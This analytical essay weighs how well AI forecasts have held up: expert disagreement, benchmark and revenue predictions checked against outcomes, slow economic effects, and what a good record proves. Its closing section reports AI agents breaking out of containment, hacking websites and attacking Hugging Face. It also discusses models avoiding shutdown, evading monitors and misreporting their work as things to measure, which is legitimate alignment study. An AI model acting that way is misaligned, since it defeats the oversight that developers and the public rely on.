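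The experts did not agree on which risks matter most. Each named three top concerns, and the most common, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 26.8% of the lists. If everyone had chosen at random, each risk would have appeared on 12.5%. The experts also differed sharply over how likely the worst outcomes were, particularly for risks without precedent, such as misaligned AI. Saeri and colleagues write that the Delphi method "exposes rather than resolves" these disagreements, and suggest trying adversarial collaboration instead. The Forecasting Research Institute's experience gives little reason to expect adversarial collaboration to resolve them.

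The main article reports the experts' final ratings but not how much those ratings changed between rounds, so the experts may have agreed about the extremes from the start. The organisers showed participants a chart of everyone's answers, which encourages people to join the majority. But to save time, they also filled in each participant's previous answers, which makes it easy to leave them unchanged.

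### The three beliefs under argument

None of these four studies tested the claim that AGI is at most about five years away. In the 2023 project, the two sides almost entirely agreed on whether very capable AI would arrive by 2100. The two groups in the tournament gave timelines 14 years apart, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* later found that both had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. Superforecasters have since moved their AGI date closer, which fits the sceptics' statement in 2023 that demonstrations would persuade them more than theory.

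Participants in the 2022 tournament discussed scaling, but it was not one of the tournament's questions. One team wrote that the scaling hypothesis had grown more popular and made short timelines more credible, while others recorded the view that deep learning was a dead end. Most of the evidence that people now argue about did not yet exist. Nobody measured whether the exchange changed anyone's mind.

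In the 2023 project, the concerned group's most important cruxes were about alignment and alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and whether AI would be observed seeking power. The Delphi experts came closer to judging how tractable alignment is. They thought "pragmatic" safety measures would cut the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI by 2030 from about 17% to 9%. But they counted $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe, and each expert had to imagine what the measures would be.

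A better experiment would separate the effect of reading the other side's reasons from the effect of seeing its estimates. Organisers could recruit people without regard to their views and record each person's private estimate of, say, the chance of AGI by 2031. They would then show a random third only the other side's estimates, another third only its reasons, and the rest neither. If seeing estimates changed people's answers as much as reading reasons did, deference would explain most of the change. If reading reasons changed answers more, in both directions, and the change was still there in a second private survey a month later, the new agreement would deserve much more weight.

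## Have the shared beliefs been borne out so far?

The three beliefs won't be settled for years, but many smaller forecasts about AI can now be checked. Forecasters mostly underestimated how quickly AI's abilities would improve. The clearest overestimates were about AI's effect on jobs and how quickly people would start using it.

### Forecasts that were too slow

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what the leaders expected within six months took six to 18 months.

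Todd has a stake in this result. In March 2025 he published an article arguing that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many people accused him of believing the companies' hype. He also chose which forecasts to compare. However, he reports his own misses. In August 2025 he forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. His forecast was more optimistic than most, but the score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

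He gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often picked a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how scores grow. The amount of progress that lifts a score from 2% to 4% can lift another from 10% to 20%, not just to 12%.

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel made similar errors, so Todd's choice of examples can't explain the whole pattern.

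| Question | Who forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Expert panel | 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on hard programming problems (LiveCodeBench Pro) | Expert panel | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| Length of software task AI completes 80% of the time | Expert panel | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May 2026 |
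| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize problem | Expert panel | 60% chance by 2040 | September 2026 |

The programming result is less dramatic than it looks. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's post pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had solved one each, and together they had solved three different problems.

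The forecast about software tasks used METR's measurements of the longest task that any model could complete with 80% reliability, based on how long the task would take a person. That figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. More than four-fifths of the growth that the median expert expected by the end of the year had therefore happened within three weeks.

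The Millennium Prize problems are seven questions that the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000. Mathematicians had solved only one when the panel answered in 2025, and the experts disagreed widely about the rest. Murphy and colleagues report that a quarter of them gave AI more than an 81% chance of solving one or substantially helping by 2040, while another quarter gave it less than 30%. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, after thousands of AI agents worked on it for 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster accused OpenAI of copying the approach that he and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge had spent months developing, according to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*. OpenAI denied having had access to their work. The dispute doesn't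 affect the forecast, because Buckmaster and Alpöge were also using AI.

The solution doesn't prove the median expert's 60% forecast wrong, but it came surprisingly early. If the chance was the same in every year up to 2040, the median expert would have given about a 6% chance of a solution within the first 12 months. Todd gave a 7% chance of one by December 2027. The AI researchers AI Impacts surveyed in December 2024 were further off, with a median date of about 2054.

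Comparisons like these also make forecasters look more cautious than they were. If someone predicts an event for December 2026, an early arrival is known as soon as it happens, but a late one can't be confirmed until the date has passed. Suppose 100 such forecasts are unbiased, with half the events coming early and half late. Anyone who scores them in October will find only early arrivals and conclude that the forecasters were too cautious. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in AI revenue by the end of 2026 may turn out to be too high, but it isn't due yet. This bias can't explain why AI passed the panel's 2030 forecasts four or five years early on two tests, but it is a reason to prefer forecasts scored on a fixed date.

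### Forecasts scored on a fixed date

Epoch AI avoids the problem in its review of forecasts for 2025 by comparing every answer with the actual figure at the end of the year. Half of the 421 forecasters expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030.

| Measure | When people forecast | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning research problems (1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
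| Repairs to real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

These forecasters predicted test scores much more accurately than the expert panel did. OpenAI's o3 raised the FrontierMath score to 24% around the time of the survey, which made 40% easier to foresee, but Todd also knew about o3 and still forecast a lower score for a year later. The group did worse on revenue and public concern, expecting about half the revenue that the companies earned and more than three times the actual level of concern. An out-of-date starting figure caused part of the revenue error, but Epoch AI calculates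 that people who used the right figure would still have forecast far too little.

People in this survey who expected HLMI by 2030 forecast the 2025 results about as well as those who expected it later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance. People who think AGI is far off can still expect fast progress on tests. Ege Erdil, who has argued publicly that AGI is decades away, disagrees with Eli Lifland of *AI 2027* mainly about how much test scores reveal about progress towards it. The survey also leaves out most real sceptics. Nine in ten respondents expected HLMI by 2040, so the comparison is mainly between people who expected it in the 2020s and people who expected it in the 2030s.

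Sceptics were better represented in the 2022 persuasion tournament. By September 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers, which the Forecasting Research Institute compared with the forecasts. Three of these questions concerned AI's performance on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and a fourth concerned AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. On average, experts had given the actual outcomes of these four questions a 24.6% chance, and superforecasters 9.7%. The biggest surprise was that AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, which experts had given an 8.6% chance and superforecasters 2.3%.

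In the same tournament, experts were more accurate than superforecasters about AI but less accurate about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median climate expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. In both fields, the specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. The AI experts and climate experts were different people, and a few questions can't establish a general pattern. But if specialists are generally optimistic about their own subject, the AI experts may have been more accurate partly because AI happened to progress quickly.

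Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. Neither group's typical member beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but even the median did not clearly beat that rule.

### Forecasts that were too fast

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, predicted that within about five years computers would read medical scans better than any radiologist and that the profession would disappear. Ten years later the profession is still growing. In 2026 Hinton explained, as quoted in a Townhall opinion piece against regulating AI, that cheaper scans led hospitals to order more of them, so they still needed radiologists. He also said he had based his idea of the job on one former student who "didn't particularly like people" and only interpreted scans.

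Hinton's prediction was more accurate about interpreting scans than about radiologists' jobs. He says around a hundred AI systems for interpreting scans have federal approval. His mistake gives some support to the researchers who told AI Impacts that machines would be able to do every task decades before they could do every occupation. Those who have watched a profession survive the automation of its main task may have had good reason to predict that gap.

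AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) records this and three other misses. Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk predicted that it would be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and Sam Altman predicted that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. Of the five settled forecasts, only the Olympiad gold medal came true. That is a poor record, but the site, which names no authors, deliberately picks the loudest predictions. It also counted three of its six open forecasts as on track. Its verdicts depend on wording too, since "code" could mean what programmers at a frontier lab write or all the code in the world.

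Todd describes company leaders as only slightly too optimistic, which fits their short-range forecasts better than their longer ones. If things they expect in six months take up to 18, their forecasts can be off by a factor of three, which is only a year in this case. If the same factor applied to a forecast of AGI in three years, AGI would arrive in three to nine years. An arrival in the later part of that range would make the belief in AGI within five years false.

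### Better models, much the same economy

The commentator Richard Hanania separates two predictions that people often conflate: that AI will improve very fast, and that it will transform the world. He thinks the first has clearly come true, which makes it more puzzling to him that the predicted growth, job losses and radical changes to daily life have not appeared.

The economic data support him so far. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy to estimate the effect of the rush to build data centres. He found that the building raised GDP by only about 0.3%, because most of the equipment is imported. Together with the accompanying rise in share prices, it raised GDP by about 0.6% and lowered the unemployment rate by 0.3 percentage points. These figures measure spending because of AI rather than the work AI does, so they would have been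 much the same if the data centres had stood idle. Furman thinks AI is beginning to raise productivity as well, but calls the signs "debatable and not large". He also warns that his estimates come from a single model.

Economists at the Federal Reserve reached a similar conclusion in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026). They found small and mixed effects on jobs and a small effect on productivity, and they attribute the recent rise in productivity growth mainly to causes that predate generative AI. Most firms still used AI lightly or not at all. They did most of their analysis by June 2026, so it cannot reflect the models released that autumn.

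The labs' revenue is consistent with this. An annual rate of $100 billion is extraordinary for two young companies, but it is only about 0.3% of US GDP, and some of it comes from customers in other countries.

The gap has two main explanations. Firms may be slow to reorganise around a technology that already works, or test scores may overstate how useful the models are. If slow reorganisation is the cause, firms that use AI heavily should already be pulling ahead of similar firms that don't. Even those heavy users should show only modest gains if the scores are misleading. National statistics can't show which explanation is right.

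The gap counts against anyone who defines AGI by economically valuable work and says it has already arrived. It counts less against people who expect AGI around 2030, because many of them predicted it. Todd wrote in March 2025 that most of the economy would probably carry on as normal for a while, and most forecasters agreed. An earlier group, competing in a forecasting tournament with cash prizes, did worse. They underestimated AI's progress on tests but overestimated computing power, the number of research papers and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators, according to an analysis published by Open Philanthropy.

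### A sceptic's forecasts

In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* (March 2026), Marcus argued that people who warn of imminent AGI had helped cause the race they feared, by giving AI companies free publicity and persuading governments that language models were vital to national power. He quoted the writer Casey Mock's verdict that the doomers' predictions had been "nearly without exception, wrong". Marcus thought AGI might be 10 or 20 years away, and that even this left little time to prepare.

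He also repeated a list of weaknesses from the summer of 2025: language models invented facts, planned badly, broke the rules of chess and could not judge how likely their own beliefs were to be true. He saw no evidence that they could compete with human scientists and technologists outside menial work such as completing lines of code, and he struggled to name any domain in which they acted without human help. He wrote that expecting solutions to all of these problems within 24 to 36 months "beggars belief".

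Two items on the list were out of date within about a year. AI solved a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations, and had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October 2026. The agents that worked on Navier–Stokes for 88 hours, and those that attacked Hugging Face, acted with a great deal of independence. Marcus had also dismissed a July 2025 forecast by Eric Schmidt as "pure fantasy". Todd names it as one of the few forecasts that predicted the progress in mathematics. Marcus was badly wrong about how quickly AI would contribute to science, and Schmidt was right.

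The complaint about reliability has held up better, since GPT-6 Astra can work alone for far less time when the required success rate is 80% instead of 50%. Marcus's deadline is the summer of 2027 at the earliest. He doubted only that developers would solve all of the problems by then, so he will be right if even one remains, which makes his prediction safe but a weak test of whether AGI is near.

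His political argument does not depend on how accurate the forecasts were, because a warning can speed up a race whether or not it is true. But his charge that the doomers oversell the technology looks weaker after a year in which people underestimated AI more often than they overestimated it.

### How much a good record proves

Suppose a forecaster knows nothing about AI but always bets on fast progress. On 20 independent questions, each as uncertain as a coin toss, the forecaster would get all 20 right about once in a million attempts. But if the general pace of AI progress decides all 20 answers, and is equally likely to be fast or slow, the forecaster would get all 20 right half the time.

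Real forecasts about AI fall somewhere between these extremes. Epoch AI notes that scores on the five tests in its review tend to rise together, perhaps because they all reflect the same underlying ability. Revenue and the length of tasks that AI can complete also depend partly on that ability. Somebody who expected rapid progress in 2025 and was right about ten tests has therefore shown little more than somebody who was right about two. Likewise, ten failed forecasts count against a sceptic little more than two would, since all ten may stem from the same mistake.

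Luck can also make a whole group look expert. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, checked the 32 milestones in AI Impacts' 2016 survey about six years later. Six had gone faster than the researchers' median forecast and six slower, which is what unbiased forecasts should produce. Then he checked the 2022 survey, which asked mostly new respondents the same questions. AI had reached nine of the milestones, all earlier than this group predicted, and eight so early that the group had given them less than a 10% chance. Several had already happened when the researchers answered. For example, they expected AI to be able to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, but judges decided it had met that standard in 2019.

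Alexander suspects that respondents in both years relied on a rough sense of what sounded reasonable, with a few years for an easy task, 10 for a harder one and 50 for a very hard one. Those timelines happened to be about right in 2016. By 2022 the easier tasks were months away or already done, so the same habit produced bad forecasts. The order in which researchers expected AI to manage the tasks barely correlated with the actual order (0.1 to 0.2).

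Even the good result from 2016 did not last. Those researchers expected AI to prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals in 2066. Alexander did not count this forecast against them because it was not yet due, but it has since turned out to be about 40 years too late.

A better measure is whether people correctly predicted which things would move fast and which slowly. Someone who expected everything to speed up would have been right about mathematics and wrong about employment. Forecasters who expected both rapid gains on tests and a largely unchanged economy, as Todd did, showed more understanding than their test forecasts alone suggest. *AI 2027* has a mixed record. According to Todd, events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario, so at 80% a development due after two years would take two and a half. Yet revenue grew faster than in the scenario, which had the leading company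 earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

Superforecasters, AI experts and the public have different training and different reasons to care about AI, but they mostly erred in the same direction about its abilities. Because their errors were correlated, the agreement among cautious forecasters between 2022 and 2025 was much weaker evidence than the number of people suggested. Forecasters have since moved their dates earlier, many of them based on the same METR data, and could now share an error in the opposite direction.

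Short-term accuracy doesn't help us judge who is right about the end of the century either. In the persuasion tournament, the correlation between forecasters' accuracy on the 38 settled questions and their estimates of various long-term risks was close to zero.

The record mainly rules out one objection to the belief that AGI is near, which is that the people who expect it always exaggerate. It cannot show that the remaining steps will be as quick as the last ones. The tournament will provide a small test in 2030, when its organisers check whether Nick Bostrom has affirmed that AGI exists. In 2022, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that he would have done so by then, and experts gave 9%.

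The belief in scaling has had a more direct test. Todd predicted in March 2025 that pretraining, reinforcement learning, extra computation at answer time and better software for running agents would all keep delivering gains through 2028. For the first year and a half, they have. This supports the broad version of the belief, in which better algorithms count as scaling. It gives little support to the narrow version, because Jared Kaplan says algorithms have contributed most of the recent gains.

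### Has anyone correctly forecast alignment?

Very few forecasts about alignment can be checked yet. The closest to the topic in Epoch AI's review concern the risk levels that OpenAI assigned to its own models under its 2023 safety framework. The median forecaster gave a 65% chance that the level for autonomy, which covers abilities such as avoiding shutdown, would rise from low to medium in 2025, and a 60% chance of the same for cybersecurity. Both rose. The level for chemical, biological and nuclear risks also rose from medium to high, which forecasters had given only a 30% chance. But these levels measure what a model can do and would rise just as fast for a perfectly obedient model, so they don't show whether OpenAI can control its models.

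In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes something closer to an alignment prediction. He recalls that 20 years ago even sceptical colleagues would have agreed that an AI takeover could not come without warning. People would first see AI agents break out of containment, conspire to hack websites in pursuit of strange goals, and solve major mathematical problems, and that would be the time to panic. By September 2026 all of these things had happened, and Aaronson criticises people who respond by choosing a new sign to wait for.

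This is a memory of what people used to say, without a date or a probability, so nobody can score it as a forecast. It was also conditional, since people said only that the signs would come before any takeover. How much the signs should worry someone depends on how likely they were to appear in a world that stays safe. If someone gave a takeover a 5% chance, was sure these signs would come first, and thought they had a 25% chance of appearing in a safe world, seeing them should raise the 5% to about 17%. If that person instead thought the signs had an 80% chance of appearing in a safe world, the estimate should rise only to about 6%.

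Aaronson's example is evidence against the view that such behaviour was pure science fiction, but it can't show whether researchers will learn to prevent it, which is what the belief in solvable alignment is about. To test that belief, forecasters would have to predict measurable results, such as how often next year's models will misreport their own work in a fixed set of tests, or whether outside investigators will catch a model evading its monitors. If Jan Leike is right that alignment increasingly looks solvable, the rate of misreporting should keep falling as models become more capable, including when they believe nobody is checking. MIRI's supporters would expect the rate to fall in the tests but rise again once a model has more to gain from lying.
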